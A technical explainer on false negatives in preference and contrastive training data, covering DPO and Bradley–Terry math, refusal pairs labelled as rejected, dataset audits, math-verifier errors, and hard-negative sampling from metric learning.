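# False negatives in preference data: what models learn when acceptable answers are marked as rejected

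## Preference pairs, negatives and the ways a negative can be false

Developers use preference data to teach a language model which answers people prefer. Each preference pair contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. The rejected response is called a negative, and training pushes the model away from it. Training on these pairs usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

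Sometimes the rejected response is acceptable too, which makes it a false negative. Suppose a user asks for something unsafe and a model produces two answers, "I can't help with that" and "I won't assist with this". Both refuse, but the format requires a winner, so the first is labelled chosen and the second rejected. This situation is common. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) drew two answers to each unsafe prompt from chat models that already refused fairly often, and used a reward model (a network that scores responses) to pick the winner. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals.

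Researchers in metric learning, who train models to place similar items close together and dissimilar items far apart, encountered false negatives years earlier. Their loss functions closely resemble those used for preference data, so at least some of what they learned may apply to preference data too.

### How a pair is made

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the classic procedure, in which a fine-tuned model answers each prompt twice and human labelers say which answer they prefer. Today another model often does the judging. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling four responses per prompt, scoring them with a judge model, and pairing the highest scorer with the lowest, breaking ties at random. The aim was to get pairs with large differences in score, but this method only compares the responses with each other, so the rejected one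 can still be good if all four are.

Some pipelines label pairs without judging the responses. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the pairs used to train Olmo 3, an open model family, the chosen response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. Because the label depends on which model wrote the response, a good answer from the small model is still marked as rejected. *Olmo 3* (2025) argues that the difference between two responses matters more than the quality of either.

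Some preference pairs are built to teach a model to refuse unsafe requests. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese video company Bilibili used a system prompt to make their fine-tuned model refuse such requests, then paired that refusal as chosen with the model's ordinary answer as rejected. If the ordinary answer was already a refusal, the pair contains two refusals, one of them marked as rejected, unless someone filters the pair out.

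### From a comparison to a loss

Learning from comparisons requires some link between the quality of two responses and the chance that a judge prefers one of them. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

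Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, each response has a probability of one half, and if they differ by 2, the response with the higher reward has a probability of about 0.88.

To estimate the rewards, developers can train a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, by minimizing

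$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it. In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning then tunes the language model toward high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from its starting point.

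Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same goal, high reward minus a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, whose best solution has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In this formula $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal model gives to response $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (the frozen starting model), and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Now put the trained model $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, in the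 place of $\pi^*$, and write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. The difference between the two rewards, called the reward margin, becomes

$$m = \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this margin inside the logistic function, again averaged over the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$:

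$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big].$$

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-m)$. The weight is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the model learns to rank it correctly.

In the running example, $y_w$ is "I can't help with that" and $y_l$ is "I won't assist with this". The loss has no term for the quality of the rejected response, so at the start of training this second refusal gets the same weight as a page of dangerous instructions would.

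The standard loss in contrastive learning, which Chuang, Robinson and colleagues set out in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020), compares one positive example with $N$ negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s_i^-}}.$$

A network $f$ turns each item into a vector. The score $s^+ = f(x)^\top f(x^+)$ measures how similar an item $x$, the anchor, is to a positive example $x^+$, for instance a cropped copy of the same photograph. The score $s_i^- = f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$ does the same for the anchor and negative number $i$. With a single negative, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s^+}$ leaves

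$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s^+ - s^-)}} = -\log \sigma(s^+ - s^-).$$

This is the logistic form of both preference losses. Replacing each similarity score with $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ for the corresponding response gives DPO, with the prompt as the anchor.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, derived the same identity differently. They treated preference training as fitting a probability model with an intractable normalizing constant, which they estimated from a few sampled responses. With one sample, their loss equals the DPO loss. On this reading, a rejected response is a sample that represents everything else the model might have written, so it need not be bad.

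Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) also apply the many-negative form to preference data in *HPS*, treating every response except the top-ranked one as a negative. They wanted to stop a model from learning that a mildly harmful answer is fine because a worse one exists. But their method also makes a good runner-up a negative, and they offer a separate extension for prompts with several valid answers.

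### Why practitioners look for near-target negatives

A near-target negative, called a hard negative in metric learning, closely resembles the chosen example. The main argument for using hard negatives is based on the gradient, which determines how training changes the model. Each pair's gradient is scaled by the weight $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin between the chosen example and the negative. This weight falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5, so the model learns almost nothing more from a negative it already separates well from the chosen example.

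*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (Xiong, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) explains why randomly chosen negatives contribute little to training a search engine. As the loss on a negative approaches zero, so does its gradient. In a collection of millions of documents, only a handful could be mistaken for the right one, so a small random batch will almost never contain any of them. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues instead searched the whole collection with the model in training and used the wrong documents it ranked highest as negatives.

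The argument needs a small adjustment for DPO. Before the first training step, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of one half, however different its two responses are. Easy pairs lose weight as training continues, often quickly.

Preference data gives another reason to keep negatives close to the preferred response, because if chosen responses are usually longer, a model can satisfy the loss by writing more. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), where models extract related clauses from documents, the negatives stay close to the preferred extraction, and most replace an item instead of adding or omitting one, so length is less predictive of the label. For the same reason, the developers of LLM-jp-4 dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

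Definitions of "close" vary. Zou and colleagues use it for a rejected response whose reward is near that of the preferred one, while Chen and colleagues favor candidates that the model in training currently rates highly. Others compare the text of the responses. Our two refusals have similar meanings and presumably similar rewards, but they share only two of their five words, so a filter based on word overlap could fail to identify them as close.

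Recent evidence also counts against using near misses as negatives. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 72 billion parameters on coding problems, keeping the prompts and chosen responses fixed and varying only the source of the rejected responses. In all 18 configurations, models did better when the rejected responses were failed programs from smaller models than when they were the trained model's own failures. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 59.73% to 63.28% as the share of rejected programs from a one-billion-parameter model rose from zero to 100%.

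Every rejected program had failed at least one unit test, so false negatives are an unlikely explanation. Cai and colleagues point instead to the contrast within each pair. If a task calls for `max(xs)`, the wrong answer `min(xs)` differs from it in exactly what the model should learn. The near miss `max(0, max(xs))` is wrong only because it adds a floor of zero, so rejecting it partly trains the model against the correct answer.

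### How a negative can be false

Searching for negatives close to the target also yields more false negatives. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) wanted negatives that truly differ from the anchor but that the model currently places close to it. These aims conflict because the closest items are also the most likely to belong to the anchor's own class. *SimANS* (2022) describes the same problem in text search, where false negatives tend to resemble the positives, so choosing the top-ranked candidates as negatives brings in false ones.

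The kind of false negative in a preference pair matters. The simplest kind is a rejected response equivalent to the chosen one, as when both are equally good refusals. Such a pair is a tie, and the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for ties, as Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). The model can give each response a probability of one half, but one must still be labelled the winner, so chance or some small habit of the judge decides which. Many developers avoid the problem by discarding data. Meta's Llama 3 team dropped pairs with similar responses, and the Qwen2 team kept only the responses that its reward model ranked highest and lowest.

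Now suppose the chosen refusal had also suggested where the user could find help. "I won't assist with this" would lose fairly but still be an acceptable response. The comparison is correct, and a problem arises only if training suppresses the rejected response instead of ranking it slightly lower. Such pairs are common in open-ended writing, where one reference answer is "rarely the unique optimum", as Li and colleagues put it. The Bradley–Terry model can represent a slight preference. If a hundred people judged the pair, the plain refusal would win some of the votes, and the estimated gap in reward would be small. A single label per pair doesn't show how strongly people prefer the chosen response.

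A response can also be wrong for its own prompt and right for a nearby one. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a boundary failure and gives the example of a model that writes a fluent, accurate answer in three bullet points when the prompt asks for a Chinese answer in exactly two. Refusals can fail the same way. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer process and the model replies "I won't assist with this", the labeler rightly rejects the reply, though it would have been a good answer to a nearby unsafe prompt.

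A boundary failure is a false negative only in an extended sense, because its label is correct. It becomes harmful if the rejection spreads to other prompts, which can happen because the model uses the same parameters to answer all of them. Not every near miss is a boundary failure of this useful kind. Wang and colleagues collected 2,428 responses that met at least half of their prompt's constraints but not all of them. After strict filtering, they kept 282 for which they could write a natural prompt that the response satisfied.

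A reversed label is a different fault, in which the rejected response is better than the chosen one. This happens, for example, when dangerous instructions are marked as chosen and a refusal is marked as rejected. The pipeline in *FinTrace* (2026), built for models that carry out financial tasks with software tools, distinguishes reversed labels from ties. A judge model compares a reference solution with the trained model's own attempt and either picks the better one or declares a tie. The pipeline keeps a pair only if the reference wins.

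The distinction matters because swapping the two labels repairs a reversed label but doesn't help with the two refusals, where an acceptable answer would still be marked as rejected. If the loser was slightly worse, the swap creates a reversed label. For a boundary failure, the swapped label is wrong under the original prompt and right under the nearby prompt. A cleaning method that only looks for pairs to flip will leave most false negatives in place.

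### Where the two fields differ

Contrastive learning usually draws its negatives at random from unlabeled data, so some of them will be false. With ten equally common classes, each negative has a one-in-ten chance of sharing the anchor's class, and a set of 256 will contain about 26 that do. Because this rate follows from the class frequencies, Chuang and colleagues could correct for it in their debiased loss. When class labels are available, as in some metric learning, researchers can instead choose negatives they know to be different, as Robinson and colleagues note.

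A preference pair has one negative, which a person or a model has usually judged, or a rule has at least selected. How often that negative is false depends on the judge, the prompts and the sampling, and cannot be calculated from class frequencies. A false negative also has more influence on the update in a preference pair, where it is the only negative, than in a set of 256, where many of the others are true negatives.

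Embedding models and language models also differ in their outputs. An embedding model gives each item a position, and two items can move apart without a third coming closer to either. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step, and these probabilities add up to one. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the probabilities of all possible responses also add up to one. If training makes "I won't assist with this" less likely, the lost probability must go to other responses. It may go to "I can't help with that", to a third refusal, or to an answer that complies with the unsafe request. The DPO loss does not determine which, because it contains only the two responses in the pair. Even the chosen refusal can become less likely while the loss improves, which Razin and colleagues named likelihood displacement.

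## Audits: how often rejected answers are acceptable

Anyone who reads "I can't help with that" next to "I won't assist with this" can see that the rejected refusal is acceptable. But preference datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs, so researchers usually have a second model check them, and the result depends on the question they give it. If they ask which refusal is better, the model has to pick one and will contradict the label about half the time. If they ask whether the label is wrong, it can answer no. The check detects the false negative only if they ask whether the rejected refusal would be acceptable on its own.

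### Pairs that a second judge ranks the other way

In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model, FsfairX, to score both responses in each pair from five public DPO datasets. The chosen response scored higher in only 70–80% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The scores matched the labels more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, whose creator made the rejected programs by inserting bugs. Even there, some rejected programs work exactly like the chosen ones and lack only the explanatory comments, so they are false negatives if the standard is working code.

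A disagreement rate of 20–30% is not a false-negative rate. FsfairX gives each response a number, so it will nearly always rank one above the other, even in a tie. Let $t$ be the share of ties, $q$ the share of reversed labels among the other pairs, and $e$ the reward model's own error rate on those pairs. If its errors are unrelated to the labeling errors, the expected disagreement is

$$d = \frac{t}{2} + (1-t)\big[q(1-e) + (1-q)e\big].$$

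If the reward model disagrees with 25% of the labels, it could mean that half the pairs are ties and that the model and the labels are both right on the rest. It could also mean that there are no ties and a quarter of the labels are reversed, or that every label is right and the reward model is wrong a quarter of the time.

Ties and judge error both seem to be common in UltraFeedback. Its developers collected responses from 17 language models and had GPT-4 score them. Djuhera and colleagues write that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and rejected responses the same score, which made the choice between them arbitrary. They also cite UltraFeedback's own figures of 59–68% for human agreement and 66–71% for its reward model's accuracy. Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree 50% of the time.

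Another limitation is that FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, and so on some of the labels it was checking, which probably raised its agreement with them. A second reward model produced a similar spread of score differences on TuluDPO and ORPO, but this is only mildly reassuring because two models can produce the same spread while disagreeing about which pairs are mislabeled.

### What filtering gained

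Djuhera and colleagues then dropped the pairs that FsfairX ranked the other way and trained two models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, on the remaining pairs. Both models' average scores over 14 benchmarks rose by about 0.5 to 1.5 points on all five datasets. On UltraFeedback, the Llama model's average rose from 51.39 to 52.85.

Most of the gain may have come from removing reversed labels, which this filter does better than removing false negatives. It drops a tie only when the reward model scores the rejected response higher, so about half of the ties remain, each with an acceptable answer marked as rejected. It also keeps pairs in which the rejected answer was acceptable but worse than the chosen one. The filter was not enough by itself to build a good mixture. When the team applied only this filter to data from all five sources, the Llama model scored 51.74,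 against 53.96 for unfiltered TuluDPO.

Another comparison, on the newer HelpSteer3 dataset, came closer to testing near-ties. The team kept either the pairs where FsfairX agreed with the label or only the 40% of pairs with the largest reward gaps. The first filter slightly raised both models' average scores, while the second lowered them by about one point for Llama and somewhat less for Qwen. The drop could mean that pairs with small gaps are worth keeping, or simply that discarding 60% of the data hurts performance.

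### Asking whether the label is wrong

An audit can also look for faulty labels instead of ranking every pair again. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) used a language model as a judge to confirm that preference data contained some noise, which includes incorrect and inconsistent labels.

The two kinds of audit can give different rates on the same data. A judge that lets the label stand when two responses are close should find fewer faulty labels than a reward model that has to rank them. The label on our two refusals would pass the judge's check, as would the labels on many of the refusal pairs described earlier. A low rate of faulty labels would suggest that few are reversed, but it wouldn't show how many rejected answers are acceptable.

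Reversed labels are still worth finding. When Huang and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO performed much worse.

### How the construction of a dataset decides what it rejects

Some false negatives arise before anyone compares two responses. Suppose a developer asks an expert to write one good answer to each prompt and marks every model-written answer as rejected. Any good model-written answer is then a false negative, however careful the expert was.

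*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset with a similar design but with a safeguard. Seven scholars spent about a year building it to teach models a framework grounded in Islamic ethics, theology and law. It contains 5,386 preference pairs for 2,243 prompts. Of these prompts, 95.8% have exactly one accepted response, and most have two or three rejected ones. Experts wrote the accepted response in 91.0% of the pairs, and models wrote all the rejected responses.

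The safeguard against false negatives is to judge each response separately. The experts rated model responses as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and only the unacceptable ones could become negatives. They left 303 prompts out of the preference data because nobody had explicitly marked a response to them as unacceptable. The rejected responses are therefore not false negatives by the experts' own standard. A pipeline that recorded only which response won would have lost this information.

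Two risks remain. First, each prompt has only one accepted response, so the dataset gives little evidence of how many other answers would be acceptable, although the framework allows several legitimate positions on many questions. In the companion data for supervised fine-tuning, the experts gave alternative responses to 236 prompts. Second, authorship almost coincides with the label, much as it did in the Olmo 3 pairs. A model can achieve a low loss on most pairs by learning to tell a scholar's prose from a model's, and it may then avoid acceptable answers that merely sound like a model.

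The training results don't show whether this happened. In blind comparisons, the scholars preferred the model trained with the added preference pairs in 28.0% of judgments and the one trained without them in 20.9%. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

Those comparisons also show how much qualified people can disagree. Three senior scholars who had helped shape the framework each judged the same pairs of responses to 150 new prompts. They could prefer either response, call a tie or say that both had failed. Sencar and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

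$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ the rate expected by chance. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall value was 0.142. For the two most similar models, it was 0.036, and on about a quarter of the prompts each scholar gave a different verdict.

Some of this disagreement may be error and some taste, and the difference matters for training. If one scholar overlooked a false statement, the label needs correcting. If one prefers a brief answer and another a fuller one, both answers are acceptable, and whichever is rejected becomes a false negative for some readers. Kappa does not distinguish the two cases. Repeated judgments would help to separate them, but here each scholar judged each comparison only once. A scholar who reverses a verdict on seeing the pair again was probably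 unsure or careless, while two scholars who stand by opposite verdicts more likely differ in what they value.

Quality control can also hide differences of taste before anyone measures them. While building the dataset, the team dropped a few examples on which reviewers could not agree, usually because the question had several plausible interpretations. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more consistent but removes some of the prompts most likely to have more than one good answer.

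### Correct answers that a verifier rejects

Mathematics offers a firmer standard because answers can be checked against a reference. Developers use such checks to train models by reinforcement learning, with a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong. Many verifiers use rules to compare the final answer with the reference, and they can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

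*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted how many correct answers to math problems an automatic checker rejected. The researchers had a 7-billion-parameter model answer more than 250,000 problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 answers that had the required format. Two language models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Grok-3-mini, then compared the rejected answers with the reference answers. A rejection counted as a false negative only when both models judged the answer correct.

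By this measure, 87,000 of the rejected answers (38.5%) were correct. They affected 40,000 problems, which is 42.1% of the 95,000 problems with at least one rejected answer and about 16% of the whole collection. In one source, a set of Chinese school problems, more than half of the rejections were wrong. To check the method, the researchers read 200 of the supposed false negatives themselves and found one mistake.

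Xu and colleagues sorted the errors into seven classes and 31 subclasses, again with a language model's help. In the three most common classes, the rejected answer is a paraphrase of the accepted one. Language differences were the most common, especially when the answer or the reference contained words and not only symbols. Formatting differences were second, such as a missing space or a different delimiter. Notation differences were third, as when one answer gives an interval and the other an inequality.

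To see how such a rejection affects training, consider the method Xu and colleagues used, group relative policy optimization. The model answers a problem several times, and each answer receives a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The training signal for an answer is its advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose all eight answers are correct but the checker rejects one for its notation. The seven accepted answers get an advantage of about 0.38 each, and the rejected one gets about −2.65. Training pushes down the correct answer seven times as hard as it pushes up any of the others. If the checker rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing.

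The second situation was common early in training. The checker found no correct answer for about half of the problems in a batch, compared with 35% for the language-model judges. On average, about 20% of the answers sampled during training were false negatives. By the end, the checker had wrongly rejected at least one correct answer on 46.7% of the problems for a general 7-billion-parameter model, and on 50.5% for a version specialized in mathematics.

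### What training gained from fixing the verifier

Large judges are too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small judge with 1.5 billion parameters. It reviews only answers that the rule-based checker has rejected, and adds about 6% overhead to training. They then trained both models, with and without TinyV, on 5,000 problems known to produce false negatives.

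| Benchmark | General model: rules only | General model: with TinyV | Math model: rules only | Math model: with TinyV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64 | 68.68 | 62.65 | 69.08 |
| MATH | 72.40 | 73.40 | 79.80 | 80.80 |
| AMC | 44.58 | 43.37 | 48.19 | 53.01 |
| Olympiad | 31.65 | 32.40 | 38.04 | 37.00 |
| Average | 51.82 | 54.46 | 57.17 | 59.97 |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, but much of that came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to verify. Without it, the average gain is about 0.2 points for the general model and 1.6 for the math model, and each model's score fell on one benchmark. The grading may understate the benefit, because the researchers scored the other three benchmarks with a rule-based checker, which can reject the unusual but correct forms that training with TinyV had rewarded.

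### Error rates across verifiers

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. They define the false-negative rate as the share of correct answers that a verifier rejects. The 38.5% from TinyV is something else, the share of rejected answers that were correct. If a model answers correctly with probability $p$, and the verifier has a false-negative rate $\rho^-$ and a false-positive rate $\rho^+$, the two are related by

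$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{\rho^- p}{\rho^- p + (1-\rho^+)(1-p)}.$$

If a verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, about 9% of the answers it rejects are correct when the model is right half the time, and 47% are when the model is right 90% of the time. The same verifier thus mislabels a larger share of the negatives as the model improves. TinyV's numbers fit this pattern if nearly all of the answers the checker accepted were correct, because it would then have rejected only about a tenth of the correct ones.

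The rates that Gupta and Joshi collected vary widely:

| Verifier | Tested on | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rule-based checkers | Mathematics | 7–14% | Few |
| Rule-based checkers | General science | 42–65% | Not listed |
| One rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| A language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| A math reward model | Answers with synthetic errors | 39.2% | 2.0% |

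A verifier's settings can matter as much as its type. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of common math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. The difficulty of the problem also matters. One verifier that didn't use reference answers rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

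Code more often has the opposite problem, where wrong answers are accepted, because a test suite catches only the errors it tests for. But stricter tests can reject correct answers. When language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

In another study in the review, researchers used a model's wrong answers to build a set of deliberately incorrect labels, but 16.4% of them were correct. These answers had been marked wrong because the reference was incomplete or the check for equivalence had failed.

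### The standard behind a count

Each of these counts depends on someone's idea of an acceptable answer. TinyV used one of the clearest standards available, equivalence to a reference answer, but its judges still found three problems whose references were wrong. Its manual check also covered only answers that both judges had accepted, which excluded correct answers that at least one judge missed, so 38.5% may be too low.

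Adding more model judges helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading models, used together as judges, provide about as much information as two independent votes. If an auditing model also shares training data with the labels, as FsfairX did, its agreement with them is even weaker evidence.

Open-ended answers can't be checked against a reference, and human experts don't share a single standard for judging them. The three scholars in the study by Sencar and colleagues had worked on the same framework for about a year, yet they differed substantially in how often they said both responses had failed. The false-negative rate found in an audit of rejected answers would probably depend on which of them judged the answers.

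## What metric learning found about near-target and false negatives

Much of the early work in metric learning dealt with questions that have a definite answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person. A false negative there is a labeling error, whereas scholars can disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. Researchers could therefore study what near-target negatives do when nearly all of them are true negatives, before moving on to unlabeled data, where many are false.

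### Semi-hard negatives in face recognition

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network at Google on 100 to 200 million images of about 8 million people. The network turns each photograph into a point on a sphere of radius one. It learns from triplets, each with an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ (another photograph of the same person) and a negative $n$ (a photograph of someone else). If $d$ is the squared distance between two points, the loss for one triplet is

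$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \alpha\big).$$

The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is by at least the margin $\alpha$, which was 0.2. Most randomly chosen photographs of other people already meet this condition, so the network learns nothing from their triplets. The obvious alternative to random selection is to pick the photograph of another person that lies closest to the anchor.

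Schroff and colleagues searched for hard negatives only within batches of about 1,800 images, because mislabeled and badly taken photographs would dominate the hardest examples across a whole training set. Even then, the hardest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, so that it gave every photograph the same output.

If the model collapses and puts every photograph at the same point, both distances are zero and every triplet has a loss of 0.2, the margin. A triplet whose negative is closer than its positive has a loss above 0.2, so collapsing lowers it. The remedy was to use semi-hard negatives, which are farther away than the positive but by less than the margin. Their loss is below 0.2, so collapsing would raise it. With a positive at distance 0.5, a negative at 0.3 has a loss of 0.4 and is too hard, one at 0.6 has a loss of 0.1 and is semi-hard, and one at 1.4 has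 no loss.

This rule only partly protects against false negatives. Suppose someone has labeled a photograph of the anchor's face with another person's name. It will be about as far from the anchor as a correctly labeled positive is, so roughly half the time it will be closer than the positive and the rule will skip it. Otherwise, it will often be just farther away than the positive, in the range the rule selects from.

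### Correcting for false negatives by subtraction

Without labels, nobody can check whether a negative belongs to the anchor's class. Chuang and colleagues showed that a correction is still possible if the share of false negatives is known. Let $\tau^+$ be the probability that a randomly drawn item belongs to the anchor's class, and let $\tau^- = 1 - \tau^+$. The distribution $p$ of all items is then a mixture of same-class items, with distribution $p^+$, and true negatives, with distribution $p^-$:

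$$p(x') = \tau^+ p^+(x') + \tau^- p^-(x').$$

Developers can't sample from $p^-$, but they can draw from $p$ by taking any item, and they can approximate $p^+$ with altered copies of the anchor. Solving for $p^-$ expresses the missing distribution in terms of these two:

$$p^-(x') = \frac{p(x') - \tau^+ p^+(x')}{\tau^-}.$$

The contrastive loss uses the negatives only through the sum of their terms $e^{s}$, where $s$ is an item's similarity to the anchor. An exact correction for $N$ negatives would have $N+1$ terms and need at least $N$ positive samples. Chuang and colleagues avoided this by letting the number of negatives grow, so that the sum approaches $N$ times the average of $e^s$ over true negatives. They estimated that average from $N$ random items $u_i$ and $M$ same-class items $v_j$:

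$$g = \max\left\{\frac{1}{\tau^-}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{s(x,u_i)} - \tau^+\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{s(x,v_j)}\right),\; e^{-1/t}\right\}.$$

The debiased contrastive loss puts $Ng$ in place of the sum over negatives:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{debiased}} = -\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + Ng}.$$

$g$ has a lower limit because the result of the subtraction can be negative in a small sample, and the loss might then require the logarithm of a negative number. Each score is a cosine similarity divided by a temperature $t$, so it is never below $-1/t$, and the true average of $e^s$ is never below $e^{-1/t}$.

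For example, suppose that 10% of candidates are false negatives with a similarity of 0.8 and the rest are true negatives with a similarity of 0.2, at a temperature of 1. The average of $e^s$ over all candidates is $0.1e^{0.8} + 0.9e^{0.2} \approx 1.322$. Subtracting the false negatives' contribution, $0.1e^{0.8} \approx 0.223$, and dividing by 0.9 gives 1.221, which is $e^{0.2}$, the value for true negatives.

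The recovery is exact only because the example satisfies two assumptions. The first is that the developer knows $\tau^+$ and that it is the same for every anchor, which requires all classes to be equally common. If the developer assumed $\tau^+$ was 20% in the example, the estimate would fall to 1.096 and the loss would understate the true negatives' contribution. The second is that the samples $v_j$ represent the whole class. Altered copies of the anchor usually resemble it more than other members of its class do. If their similarity were 0.95, the estimate would be 1.181, also too low.

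The correction also adjusts the average without removing individual false negatives from the sum, so training still pushes each one away from the anchor. The subtracted term offsets this by pulling the samples $v_j$ closer, and the two effects cancel over many batches if those samples are typical of the class. But when $v_j$ is a cropped copy of one dog photograph, training pulls that copy closer and still pushes photographs of other dogs away.

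Even so, the debiased loss improved results in several tests. Chuang and colleagues applied it to SimCLR, which trains an image network by treating two altered copies of a picture as a positive pair and the other pictures in the batch as negatives. On STL10, a mostly unlabeled ten-class image collection, accuracy rose by 4.26 percentage points. The gain was smaller on a set with 100 classes, where only about 1% of random negatives are false: accuracy rose from 73.58% to 74.6% with a different base method. Sentence embeddings improved on four of six tasks.

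Preference pairs are a poor fit for this correction. Chuang and colleagues proved that the error from using finite samples is at most

$$\frac{C}{\tau^-}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{\tau^+}{\sqrt{M}}\right), \quad \text{where } C = e^{1.5}\sqrt{\pi/2} \approx 5.6.$$

With $\tau^+ = 0.1$, 510 negatives and one positive sample, the limit is about 0.9. With one negative, as in a preference pair, it is about 6.9, but the loss itself would range only from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the guarantee rules nothing out. No one knows $\tau^+$ for a preference dataset either.

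### What happens when training favors hard negatives

Robinson and colleagues combined this correction with a preference for hard negatives. They gave each candidate a weight that grows exponentially with its similarity to the anchor:

$$q_\beta(x') \propto e^{\beta s(x,x')}\,p(x').$$

At $\beta = 0$ all candidates count equally, and as $\beta$ grows the most similar ones take over. In the example above, with $\beta = 5$, the false negatives have a total weight of $0.1e^{5 \times 0.8} \approx 5.46$ and the true negatives $0.9e^{5 \times 0.2} \approx 2.45$. Their share of the weighted negatives is

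$$\frac{5.46}{5.46 + 2.45} \approx 69\%.$$

False negatives make up a tenth of the candidates but, at $\beta = 5$, more than two-thirds of what the network trains against. That share would be about 17% at $\beta = 1$, 27% at $\beta = 2$ and 98% at $\beta = 10$. The loss increases this imbalance because it already pushes hardest on the most similar negatives. If the weights stay fixed during an update, false negatives account for about 80% of the total push at $\beta = 5$.

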